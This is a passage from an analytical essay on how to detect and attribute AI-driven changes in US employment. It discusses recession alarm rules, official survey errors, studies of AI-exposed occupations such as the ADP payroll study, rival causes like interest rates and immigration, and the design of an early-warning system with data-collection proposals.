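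The long history of vacancies is even less reliable. BLS's survey of openings covers only the three recessions since 2001. For earlier decades, Michaillat uses indexes of newspaper job advertisements, which researchers later adjusted and rescaled to match the survey. The series on which he tests his rules was therefore not available in 1980 or 1990. A fair test of the vacancy data would rerun the rules on every stored vintage since 2001, though three recessions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

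### What carries over to AI

Recession alarms work because unemployment rises quickly in a recession. If AI instead raised unemployment from 4.0 to 4.5 percent in equal monthly steps over three years, each step would be 0.5 / 36, or about 0.014 points. The three-month average would never be more than twelve steps above its lowest level in the past year, so *U* would peak at about 0.17 points. The Sahm rule would never trigger, although the same half-point rise within a few months would trigger it.

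| Steady rise in unemployment over three years | Highest value of *U* |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.17 |
| 1.0 points | 0.33 |
| 1.4 points | 0.47 |
| 1.5 points | 0.50 (signal) |

If we ignore random variation, the unemployment rate could rise by 1.4 percentage points, or about 2.4 million people, without triggering a signal. The combined rule has a lower threshold. A steady rise of 0.9 points over three years would trigger it, but only if vacancies fell at least as fast.

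Optimising for recessions makes this problem worse. The rule that Michaillat's 2026 algorithm selects compares unemployment and vacancies with their best levels over only eight months, and gives its first warning at 0.47 points. A rise spread over three years would have to reach 2.1 points to trigger it. Comparing unemployment with its low of the past three years would catch the half-point rise, but only at the end of those three years. Other slow changes, such as shifts in the age of the workforce, could also set off the alarm.

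A recession affects most of the labor market at once, but AI may not. Half a percentage point of the labor force is about 850,000 people. If AI affects occupations with 10 million workers, unemployment among them would have to rise by 8.5 points to raise the national rate by half a point. A 2-point rise would be serious for those workers but would add only 0.12 points to the national rate.

The combined rule is particularly unsuited to detecting a break in which employers stop hiring without laying people off. Vacancies would fall, but if unemployment stayed flat, the smaller of the rule's two indicators would remain at zero. The same would happen if people who could not find work stopped looking. Unemployment is lower now than a year ago, so neither rule is close to signaling a recession, regardless of how AI may be affecting hiring.

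The lack of past examples may be the hardest problem. Michaillat's original search failed when he gave it only the five recessions before 1956, and some of the rules it chose missed later recessions. There are no confirmed AI-driven breaks, so an analyst cannot choose a threshold by checking which values would have caught earlier ones.

An analyst can still use false alarms to set a threshold. Michaillat and Saez chose 0.3 points because it was the lowest value that gave no false alarms between 1960 and 2022. An analyst could run an AI alarm on the same decades, when AI had little or no effect on employment, and raise the threshold until the average run length was acceptable. The alarm should then stay silent during past recessions. The slowdown of 2023–2024 would be an especially useful test because it triggered false alarms from so many rules, but it began after the release of ChatGPT,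 so the analyst would first have to establish that AI did not contribute to it.

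## Showing that AI is the cause

An alarm based on total job growth responds the same way whether employers are using AI, paying higher interest rates or failing to find workers. To tell these causes apart, an analyst has to find workers, occupations or firms that each cause would affect differently.

### The rival explanations

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates and while employers were winding down the hiring boom that followed the pandemic. Higher tariffs and lower immigration came later. Any of these could have slowed hiring, but each should have left a different pattern.

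| Cause | Where hiring should fall most | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Construction and other work that depends on borrowing | Hiring recovers some time after rates fall |
| End of the pandemic hiring boom | Firms that expanded fastest in 2021–2022 | The decline stops near the old trend |
| Tariffs | Firms that rely on imported parts or on exports | The slowdown follows tariff changes, not job tasks |
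| Lower immigration | Industries and places with many immigrant workers | Unemployment stays low and wages rise faster |
| AI | Occupations whose tasks AI can do, in every industry | The gap widens as the tools improve and spread |

The effects of AI are hardest to separate from other causes in technology companies, many of which hired heavily during the pandemic and then adopted AI early. A fall in programming jobs is therefore weak evidence for any single cause. A fall in junior office jobs across hospitals, insurers and manufacturers would be better evidence for AI, since those employers have little else in common.

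Comparing employment with its earlier trend does not separate AI's effect from other causes. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report in which the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, so a uniform slowdown is unlikely. But the shortfall includes the effects of everything since 2019, and the researchers name interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as possible contributors.

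Employers' explanations for layoffs are not much help either. Erika McEntarfer, the former BLS commissioner, told HRD America's *AI jobs apocalypse?* that there is some "AI washing" in companies' statements about layoffs. A Brookings review explains that a chief executive can take more pride in crediting AI for a hiring freeze than in admitting to overhiring. McEntarfer suggests checking which jobs a company cut, since AI should affect specific roles and teams, whereas removing a layer of managers is ordinary cost-cutting.

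### How lower immigration changes normal job growth

Immigration deserves separate treatment because it changes how much job growth is normal. Let *N* be the adult population, *p* the share of adults in the labor force and *u* the unemployment rate. Employment is then

*E* = (1 − *u*) × *p* × *N*

If *u* and *p* stay the same, employment has to grow each month by

Δ*E* = (1 − *u*) × *p* × Δ*N*

*Break-even* job growth is the number of jobs that must be added each month to keep the unemployment rate steady. Suppose the adult population grows by 200,000 a month, 62 percent of adults are in the labor force and unemployment is 4 percent. Break-even growth is then 0.96 × 0.62 × 200,000, or about 119,000 jobs a month. If net immigration falls by 1 million adults a year, the adult population grows by about 83,000 less each month and break-even growth drops to about 69,000.

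That is a lasting fall of 50,000 jobs a month that AI did not cause, and it is the same size as the break in the earlier detection examples. The true effect could be larger, because working-age immigrants are more likely to work than the average adult, or smaller in the payroll survey, which misses many informal jobs.

Falling participation further lowers the job growth needed to keep unemployment steady. If the labor force shrinks by 1 million in a year, as it did in the year to November 2026, employment could fall by 80,000 a month without raising a 4 percent unemployment rate. The January 2026 population adjustment distorts the year-over-year comparison, so 80,000 is only a rough guide. But it shows why recent payroll growth of 47,000 a month is poor evidence of weak demand for workers.

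An analyst could monitor job growth minus the break-even rate instead of job growth alone. But this adds another source of revisions, because the Census Bureau estimates immigration with a long delay.

### Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations

Most studies of AI and jobs compare occupations. They measure how employment changed after a chosen date in occupations with high AI exposure, and subtract the change in occupations with low exposure:

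effect = (change in exposed occupations) − (change in unexposed occupations)

Economists call this design *difference-in-differences*. As a regression, it is

*y*ₒₜ = αₒ + λₜ + β(*E*ₒ × *A*ₜ) + εₒₜ

Here *y* is the logarithm of employment in occupation *o* in month *t*. α accounts for each occupation's normal size, and λ accounts for anything that affects all occupations equally in a given month. *E* is 1 for exposed occupations and 0 for the others, *A* is 1 from the chosen date onwards, and β is the estimated effect.

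The subtraction removes the effect of a recession that cuts every occupation by 3 percent. It also removes some of the revision problem, because the error cancels if a survey overstates employment by the same percentage in both groups. Errors that differ between industries remain, such as the 3 percent understatement that the preliminary benchmark found in the information sector.

The design works only if employment in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. That can't be observed, so researchers check whether employment in both groups grew at the same rate before the chosen date. In an *event study*, they estimate the gap between the groups separately for every month, which shows when it opened. Similar growth before the date supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because another cause may have arrived at about the same time as AI.

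The estimate also does not measure the effect on total employment. Suppose each group has 100 workers, and AI eliminates ten exposed jobs whose holders all find work in unexposed occupations. The exposed group shrinks by 10 percent and the other grows by 10 percent, so the estimated effect is minus 20 percentage points, although nobody is out of work. The estimate can also miss a fall in total employment. If uncertainty about AI made every employer hire less, λ would absorb the whole effect and β would be zero.

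### Which occupations count as exposed

On 27 August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its own classification of occupations by AI exposure, described in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). It combines five outside sources. According to TechInformed, three compare what AI can do with what each occupation requires, and two use records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. BLS converts the scores into percentile ranks and uses a clustering method to sort occupations into four exposure groups (low, moderate, high and very high). The top group contains 206 detailed occupations.

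The categories do not predict job losses. BLS places both customer service representatives and web developers in the top group, but it projects that by 2035 employment will fall by 5 percent for customer service representatives and grow by nearly 4 percent for web developers. It also warns that the categories are relative and do not distinguish work that AI takes over from work that it helps people do.

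The sources' age is a more serious weakness. The three theoretical sources are based on the AI capabilities of mid-2023 at the latest, and most of the five cover language but not images or video. The sources also treat an occupation as a bundle of separate tasks, so they miss cases where one task that AI cannot do delays the rest.

Misclassifying occupations as exposed or unexposed to AI makes a real effect look smaller. Suppose AI cut employment by 10 percent in exposed occupations and had no effect elsewhere, but a fifth of each group belonged in the other. The measured declines would be 8 and 2 percent, so the estimated effect would be 6 points instead of 10. Such errors are likely because exposure measures disagree. Brookings points out that several clerical occupations rank high on what AI could do but low on current use.

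An official classification still has one clear advantage for an early warning, because analysts who adopt it before new job figures arrive cannot later choose whichever measure gives the most striking result.

### What the household survey can show for a small group

Tracking exposed occupations in monthly official data means relying on the household survey. Its margin of error for the monthly change in national unemployment, about 425,000 people when the rate is near 6 percent, equals 0.25 points of a labor force of 170 million. For a group with a labor force of *L* and an unemployment rate of *u*, the margin is roughly

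0.25 × √(170 million / *L*) × √(*u*(1 − *u*) / 0.0564)

where 0.0564 is 0.06 × 0.94, the value of *u*(1 − *u*) for the national figure. The table applies this to four illustrative groups. The last column compares the average for one whole year with the average for the year before. It assumes that twelve months of data contain as much information as five independent months, because the survey interviews the same households repeatedly.

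| Group | Labor force | Unemployment rate | Margin for a monthly change | Margin for a change in the yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 170 million | 4% | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |
| A broad age group | 17 million | 8% | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |
| One large occupation | 1.7 million | 4% | 2.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Young workers in that occupation | 170,000 | 6% | 7.9 points | 5.0 points |

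These are 90 percent margins, and the survey would detect a real change equal to the margin only about half the time. A change has to be about 1.5 times the margin for the survey to detect it 80 percent of the time. The unemployment rate in a large occupation would therefore have to rise by about 3 percentage points in a month, or 2 points from one year to the next, before the survey could reliably detect the increase.

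Even if all 60,000 households replied, the sample would contain only about 80 members of the smallest group, about five of them unemployed. One more unemployed person in the sample would raise the group's estimated unemployment rate by more than a percentage point.

The survey's samples are small, and Dominski and Lee (2025) note in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* that its designers did not intend it to be representative of single occupations. The survey also assigns unemployed people to their most recent occupation, so it doesn't assign graduates who have never had a job to any occupation. Unemployment rates by occupation therefore leave out these graduates, whom a hiring freeze hurts most.

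Dominski and Lee nevertheless found that occupations with larger increases in AI exposure had lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. They dropped occupations with too few respondents and compared the winter of 2024–2025 with the winter two years earlier. Their design does not rule out the other causes in the first table, and several later studies of the same survey found no such pattern.

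### Payroll records from ADP

Private payroll records are large enough to track small groups of workers. The best-known study using them, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The paper sorts these employees by age and occupation, with occupations split into five equal groups by AI exposure.

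The study finds no sign of economy-wide displacement. From November 2022 to June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, while employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

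The gap comes from hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, but firms hired fewer of them. Base pay hardly moved, although the data exclude bonuses and shares.

The most specific evidence that AI is the cause comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of Claude conversations to separate automation, where a person hands a task over to AI, from augmentation, where AI helps the person do it. In a regression that included both kinds of use and total use, a one-standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with a fall of about 10 percent in young workers' employment, while augmentation had no clear relationship with it. Interest rates or tariffs would not obviously produce that difference, or confine it to young workers.

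The researchers then controlled for other differences between occupations. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that ADP has covered since 2018.

| Control | Estimated gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
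| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction work, have low AI exposure. But this test may miss the effect of the 2022 rate increases on office work, because its measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mainly captures industries that produce goods.

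Controlling for education changes the estimate a lot. With all three controls, a 90 percent interval runs from about minus 17 points to plus 1, which includes no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may act through education, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. Controlling for education would then remove part of the true effect. They treat the estimates with and without this control as the ends of a range, which is reasonable but leaves the size of the effect uncertain by a factor of two.

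A related objection is that any hiring slowdown would hurt young workers in exposed jobs. More exposed jobs tend to require a degree, so more of their workers enter the labor market at 22 or later and depend on new openings at that age. But the researchers find a similar gap in occupations where few workers have degrees, and among workers aged 18 to 21. These comparisons are some of their best evidence, because a general hiring freeze should produce a smaller gap in these groups.

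### Did the decline start too early?

The event study shows that exposed and unexposed occupations were not moving in parallel before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young workers' employment in the most exposed ones rose about 13 points from 2018–2019 to mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points.

Other researchers have dated the decline to before AI could plausibly have caused it. According to Brookings, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and argued that rising interest rates fit the timing better. Morgan Frank and colleagues reported similar results. McEntarfer dates the decline in hiring of young workers to mid-2022, more than a year before OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT that businesses could use with their own data.

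Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the decline began early but argue that the end of the pandemic boom cannot explain all of it. By November 2022 the relative position of exposed occupations was back near its pre-pandemic level, so about 13 points of the 30-point decline reversed the boom, and the other 17 came later. A return to normal should have stopped in late 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years after that, including a period when interest rates were falling.

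This is a good reply to the claim that the whole decline is an aftereffect of the pandemic. It is a weaker reply to explanations based on slow changes that also lasted, such as remote work or disrupted schooling. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, reports that with the fullest set of controls in the February 2026 version of the study, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes. A 2024 start fits the spread of AI in business much better than a November 2022 start does.

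The gap is also much smaller in official data. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large yearly household survey, with an interval from minus 5.5 to plus 1.1. The comparable ADP figure is 13.2 points. In a summary of their revised study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised Census population weights. Until newer survey data arrive, it is unclear how well the 19 percent figure applies outside ADP's clients.

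### Studies that find little or no effect

Several studies of the whole workforce find little or no effect. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises two studies by the Budget Lab at Yale that found little or no relationship between AI exposure and employment in the household survey. Yale's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear signal, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations than in others.

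These results and the ADP study can both be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4 percent of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups, so the affected workers are about 4 percent of the sample. If AI caused the whole gap, none of those workers found other jobs, and the sample was representative of the country, the loss would be about 1.4 million jobs over 43 months, or a little over 30,000 a month. Scaling that down to match the American Community Survey gives about 5,000 a month. An alarm on total payrolls would need around two years to detect the larger loss and could not distinguish the smaller one from noise.

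Unemployment among recent graduates is a more direct test. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the labor market. Their unemployment did not rise significantly compared with the previous four summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this wider measure did not rise significantly either.

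The result makes a sudden collapse in graduate employment unlikely but does not rule out a moderate effect. If the group has about 4 million people and a 7 percent unemployment rate, the margin of error for comparing one summer with the average of the previous four is about 1.5 percentage points. Comparing 2026 only with recent years could also hide a decline that began in 2024.

Unemployment insurance claims are a full count, so they have no sampling error. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts California's new claims by the AI exposure of each person's former occupation. It found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026, but claims rose and remained high among college-educated workers in exposed occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. In the September update, the three-month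 average of claims from exposed occupations fell by 4 or 9 percent, depending on the exposure measure.

Unemployment claims can show layoffs but not a hiring freeze, since people need a recent job to qualify. The ADP study would therefore predict stable statewide claims. The increases in the Bay Area and in technology could come from AI, but they could also come from the reversal of the pandemic hiring boom, which was largest there.

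Studies that compare firms disagree too. According to the Stanford lab's review, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that US firms adopting AI cut junior employment sharply relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern as in the ADP data, but no difference between firms that encouraged AI use and those that did not. The Danish result weakens the case that AI is the cause, because the pattern should be stronger where people use AI more. It would be less surprising if workers used AI regardless of their employer's policy, or if firms stopped hiring in anticipation of AI.

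Remote work remains a serious rival explanation. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that it could account for the falling share of junior workers among new hires in AI-exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to ADP data and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline. They suggest the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence linking graduates' unemployment in 2026 to occupations suited to remote work.

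### An estimate for the unemployment rate

Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, estimate that the natural rate of unemployment has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since the introduction of large language models. The *natural rate* is the unemployment that remains when the economy is neither in a boom nor in a slump. Ahn and Carollo, who are economists at the Federal Reserve Board, calculate it from the rates at which people lose and find jobs:

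*u*\* = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

If 1.2 percent of employed people become unemployed each month and 27 percent of unemployed people find work, the natural unemployment rate is about 4.3 percent. If the share finding work falls to 25.7 percent, the natural rate rises by 0.2 percentage points, although layoffs have not changed.

Ahn and Carollo used the household survey to estimate long-run trends in job-finding and job-loss rates for groups of workers with different AI exposure. They also grouped workers by how often job advertisements in their field asked for AI skills. Since the arrival of language models, job-finding rates have fallen more for workers who score high on both measures than for others, while job-loss rates have changed little. A separate calculation based on the growing differences between workers' chances of finding a job gives an increase of 0.1 to 0.15 points.

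They describe the 0.2 points as having "considerable uncertainty", for good reasons. The increase equals about 340,000 people and is roughly the margin of error for a single month's change in the national unemployment rate. Separating trend from cycle is also hardest at the end of the data, as the productivity studies showed. The two methods agree fairly well, but both depend on the same fall in job-finding rates, so their agreement is little evidence of whether AI caused the increase.

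A strong economy or a shrinking labor force could explain why actual unemployment fell to 4.0 percent even as the natural rate rose. Ahn and Carollo also report recent signs that job-finding is recovering among the most affected workers. If that continues, part of the change they now model as lasting could turn out to be temporary.

### Are private data faster?

Researchers get ADP's records within weeks, and the records include job titles. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP use them for a public monthly dashboard, last updated on 21 October 2026. At its launch, the dashboard covered 25,000 firms, which had employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had been shrinking by 3.8 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and growing by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed.

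The latest figures, which the dashboard gives separately for young women and young men, are less clear.

| Yearly employment growth, ages 22–25 | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, since November 2022 | −4.5% | +1.3% | 5.8 points |
| Women, past year | −5.4% | −3.6% | 1.8 points |
| Men, since November 2022 | −2.5% | +2.7% | 5.2 points |
| Men, past year | −3.1% | +1.1% | 4.2 points |

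Employment in the most exposed occupations is falling faster than before, but among young women it is now falling in the least exposed occupations too. The gap between the two groups is still widening, but more slowly, and the broader decline suggests a cause besides AI. The least exposed fifth accounts for 6.4 percent of employment in the sample, so one year's figures may not mean much.

Compared with the national workforce, the sample has too much manufacturing and wholesale trade, too little retail and hospitality, and too many people in exposed occupations. It has few firms with fewer than ten employees, and it leaves out start-ups because it includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout. If AI moves junior work from established companies to new ones, the dashboard will include the lost jobs but not the new ones.

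Private data also change after publication. The dashboard follows firms with five years of history and moves that window forward every month, so a firm that closes or changes payroll provider disappears from earlier months as well as current ones. If the lab keeps the five-year window, the window will no longer include any months before ChatGPT by the end of 2027. ADP's better-known National Employment Report uses a different, broader sample, which ADP periodically re-benchmarks to the government's tax-record count. Richardson acknowledged in *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications* that ADP had to replace a history file in June 2026 because it had built the file from outdated reference data.

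The ADP study shows how a change of method can look like a change in the economy. Earlier versions adjusted for changes at each firm and reported a decline of 13 percent with data to July 2025 and 16 percent with data to September. The current version reports 19 percent without that adjustment. On a consistent measure, the decline grew by 4 points, from 15 to 19 percent, rather than the 6 points implied by comparing 13 with 19. The researchers also improved how they match job titles to occupations and fill in missing ones, which affects about 30 percent of the sample. After these changes, the simple comparison was nearly the same, but the firm-adjusted estimates were more sensitive to the choice of method.

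Job postings are faster still, and they measure hiring plans before anyone starts work. But they cover only advertised jobs, one advertisement may stand for several openings or none, and there is no full count to benchmark them against. AI may also be making them less reliable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Emma Wiles and John Horton showing that AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling, so postings could rise while hiring falls.

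The share of postings for entry-level jobs avoids part of this problem if the extra advertisements affect all levels equally. According to the Burning Glass report, in the year to June 2026 that share was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries with widespread AI use, and almost unchanged across the broader economy. This fits the ADP results, but the average includes the hiring boom of 2021–2022, so some decline was likely even without AI.

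There is little evidence that these sources reliably predict official figures. On 24 September 2026, Berger's *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (2026) reviewed unemployment claims, Indeed's job postings, ADP's weekly figures and other indicators, and predicted that the September jobs report would probably be good. BLS first reported a gain of only 29,000 jobs, which made the forecast look wrong. In November, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026), BLS raised its August and September figures by a combined 84,000. That made the forecast look better, but the December revision undid the improvement for September.

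One forecast proves little either way, but the episode shows why a fair test is slow. The same private indicator can appear to have led the official data or to have been wrong, depending on which vintage of the official data the analyst uses. For September 2026, the tax-record benchmark needed to decide between the two will not be available until early 2028.

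## Designing an early-warning system

How sure an analyst has to be about a break depends on what will happen if the alarm is wrong. Adding a few survey questions in response to a false alarm wastes little money, but paying millions of workers could waste a lot.

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is right, *C* the net cost of acting on a false alarm, and *L* the net loss from failing to act on a true one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*. Acting is therefore the better choice when

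*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Collecting more data is a cheap response. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the appropriations committees in April for $10 million for a larger household-survey sample, $20 million to modernise that survey and $8 million for more questions to businesses about AI. Suppose that having these data a year sooner would save $1 billion in misdirected aid during a real break. The threshold probability of a break is then 38 / (38 + 1,000), or 3.7 percent, so even a poor alarm would justify the spending.

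For a costly response, suppose the government automatically pays $30 billion over a year to workers in affected occupations. If the alarm is false, the recipients still have the money, so the net loss is only the cost of borrowing, administration and poor targeting, say $12 billion. If the break is real and the government doesn't pay, say the net loss is $8 billion. Paying is then worthwhile only if the probability of a break is above 12 / (12 + 8), or 60 percent.

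The government can also wait a month for better figures. If those figures were certain to settle the question, waiting would lose only a twelfth of the $8 billion, so a government that had to commit to the whole year's payments should act now only if it was about 95 percent sure. That threshold is an upper limit, because monthly figures never settle the question completely. If the government could commit to one month at a time and stop after a false alarm, the mistake would cost only $1 billion, and the threshold would return to 60 percent.

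### How much a second source adds

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is right:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if there is a break / chance of an alarm if there is none)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that, a year ago, monthly job growth fell by 100,000. An alarm on the payroll survey that averages one false alarm every ten years has about a 10 percent chance of sounding during a year without a break. If the break did happen, the alarm has perhaps a 95 percent chance of sounding within the year. If the alarm sounds, the odds of a break rise from 1/9 to 9.5/9, a probability of 51 percent, which is still below the 60 percent needed for payments.

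The next table adds an alarm on a second source.

| Second source | Chance it sounds if the payroll alarm is right | Chance it sounds if the payroll alarm is false | Probability of a break if both sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 95% | 10% | 91% |
| Independent errors, but less sensitive | 40% | 10% | 81% |
| Partly shared errors | 95% | 50% | 67% |
| Identical errors | 100% | 100% | 51% |

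A mediocre source whose errors are independent of the payroll survey's adds more information than a sensitive source that often shares the survey's errors. If a source is both sensitive and independent, the absence of a signal is also informative. A year without a signal from such a source would lower the probability of a break from 51 to about 6 percent, whereas a year without one from the less sensitive source would lower it only to 41 percent.

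Good second sources for checking the first payroll estimate are hard to find. Later payroll estimates repeat many of its errors, the household survey's employment count is too noisy, and unemployment claims miss a hiring freeze. ADP's payroll records are probably the best candidate, although its national figures are less independent because ADP re-benchmarks them to the tax-record count.

Agreement between job counts is weak evidence that AI is the cause, because a recession would make all of them fall. If the analyst is 91 percent sure of a break and sees a 50 percent chance that AI caused it, the probability of an AI-driven break is about 45 percent. That is too low for payments that make sense only if AI is responsible, but payments that help displaced workers whatever the cause depend only on the 91 percent probability of a break.

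### Three levels of alarm

An early-warning system can have several levels, because some responses require more certainty than others. This example has three levels and assumes that the break begins in January 2027. The watch level is set to allow one false alarm every two years, and each alarm at the other two levels is set to allow one every ten years. The dates are averages, calculated with the same noise assumptions as the earlier comparison of the payroll survey with tax records.

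| Level | Inputs | Date if growth falls by 100,000 a month | Date if it falls by 50,000 | Chance of being right (100,000 fall) | What a later revision does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Payroll survey, including first releases | April 2027 | July or August 2027 | About 17% | Can cancel it within a month |
| Warning | Payroll survey and an independent source, each with its own alarm | August 2027 | June 2028 | 67–91% | Benchmark can remove the payroll evidence |
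| Confirmation | Tax-record count | Late August 2027 | December 2027 | 91–99% | Usually little for the national total |

If a break has a 10 percent chance of starting in any year, ten years would produce roughly one correct watch and five false ones, so a watch would be right about one time in six. That is easily enough to justify collecting more data. A sceptic who puts the yearly chance at 1 percent would expect only one watch in 50, or 2 percent, to be right, which is below the 3.7 percent threshold for collecting more data. Since BLS revises recent payroll figures every month, a watch should lapse automatically when the recomputed total falls back below the trigger, and a public record should show when each watch began and ended.

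The warning dates are optimistic because they assume the second source is as precise as the payroll survey. The warning's accuracy ranges from 67 to 91 percent, depending on how much the two sources share errors. If the February benchmark removes the payroll evidence while the other source still shows a break, the warning should drop to a watch.

For the smaller break, the tax records arrive before both alarms have gone off, so the system should allow confirmation without a prior warning. Another option is to pool the two sources in a single running total. For a fall of 50,000, this cuts the average delay from 13 months with the payroll survey alone to about nine and a half. Real monthly swings in employment affect both sources, which limits the gain. Pooling also gives less protection than requiring both alarms, because a large error in one source could trigger the alarm by itself.

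A confirmed payroll alarm is 91 percent likely to be right, and a confirmed warning from two fully independent sources is 99 percent likely to be right. These figures are too high if a slump in job growth is real but temporary, because every source will record it. Seasonal adjustment and later revisions to the count can also add errors, especially for single industries.

The headline job count could differ from the tax records for a long time. The benchmark that BLS publishes in February 2028 would cover only the first three months of this break, and the February 2029 benchmark would cover the rest of its first year.

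### Should an alarm trigger payments automatically?

Sahm designed her unemployment rule to start payments without a new vote in Congress. Her 2019 proposal set the first year's payments at 0.7 percent of gross domestic product, which was about $200 billion in 2024. If Congress had adopted it, the government would have sent out that money after the false alarm of July 2024, with no recession under way. The month of payment would also have depended on how BLS rounded the unemployment rate.

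Congress acted before the Sahm rule would have signalled in both of the last two recessions, passing tax rebates in February 2008 and relief payments in March 2020. These recessions are therefore poor evidence for the usual argument for an automatic trigger, which is that legislators act too late. But both were obvious emergencies. A gradual loss of entry-level jobs might never produce a month alarming enough to make Congress act, so a trigger could be more useful for AI than for recessions.

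Nobody has tested a formula on an AI-driven break. Officials using their own judgement can account for a strike, a change in the birth-death method or a fall in immigration, all of which a formula would miss. But they can also ignore politically inconvenient evidence. A formula is harder to ignore, but if it moves $200 billion when a statistic changes by a few hundredths of a point, politicians have a strong reason to pressure the agency that produces the statistic.

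A system that combines automatic triggers with votes seems best. A watch could automatically trigger funding for data collection, since a mistake would cost little. A warning could automatically start payments one month at a time, with a vote required to continue them beyond, say, six months.

If a later revision removes the alarm, the government should not ask for money back, because recipients will have spent it and the decision was reasonable given the data available at the time. Continuing the payments is a new decision that should use the revised data. To avoid stopping and restarting after every revision, the trigger can have a lower threshold for switching off than for switching on. In the earlier CUSUM example, an off-threshold of 120,000 jobs would have correctly kept the alarm on when a revision cut the running total to 155,000. The existing Extended Benefits program, which lengthens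 unemployment insurance when a state's unemployment is high, instead runs for at least 13 weeks once it starts in a state.

### Proposals for better data

The federal government already collects much of the relevant information, but in pieces that are hard to combine. Federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labor market, according to *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, August 2026), an issue brief for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. The Census Bureau can follow individual workers from one employer to the next, but those records lack occupations and arrive four to six months late. The bureau also surveys businesses about their AI use, but those surveys are not linked to the worker records.

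A hiring freeze is one of the hardest breaks to see in current data. The existing turnover survey reports job openings, hires and departures only by industry and region. The U.S. Senate's *AI DATA Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would require a monthly employer survey that reports them by occupation. It would also have the Census Bureau ask businesses how AI affects their hiring and publish the answers every quarter.

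The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) argues against adding questions about occupation to the turnover survey. Only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete it each month, and asking them about every occupation could lead some to stop responding. The foundation would rather add occupation and hours to the wage records that employers already file with states. Those records would provide far larger samples, but they are quarterly, so a monthly survey could still detect a large change sooner.

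One of the eleven proposals in Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, would combine the National Directory of New Hires with the Census Bureau's quarterly workforce data to get both speed and scale. Employers generally have to report a new hire within 20 days, so a drop in hiring could show up in the directory long before the quarterly records arrive. The combined data would show workers' age and industry, but not their occupations, which would require another of his proposals.

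Other bills are mainly about the cause:

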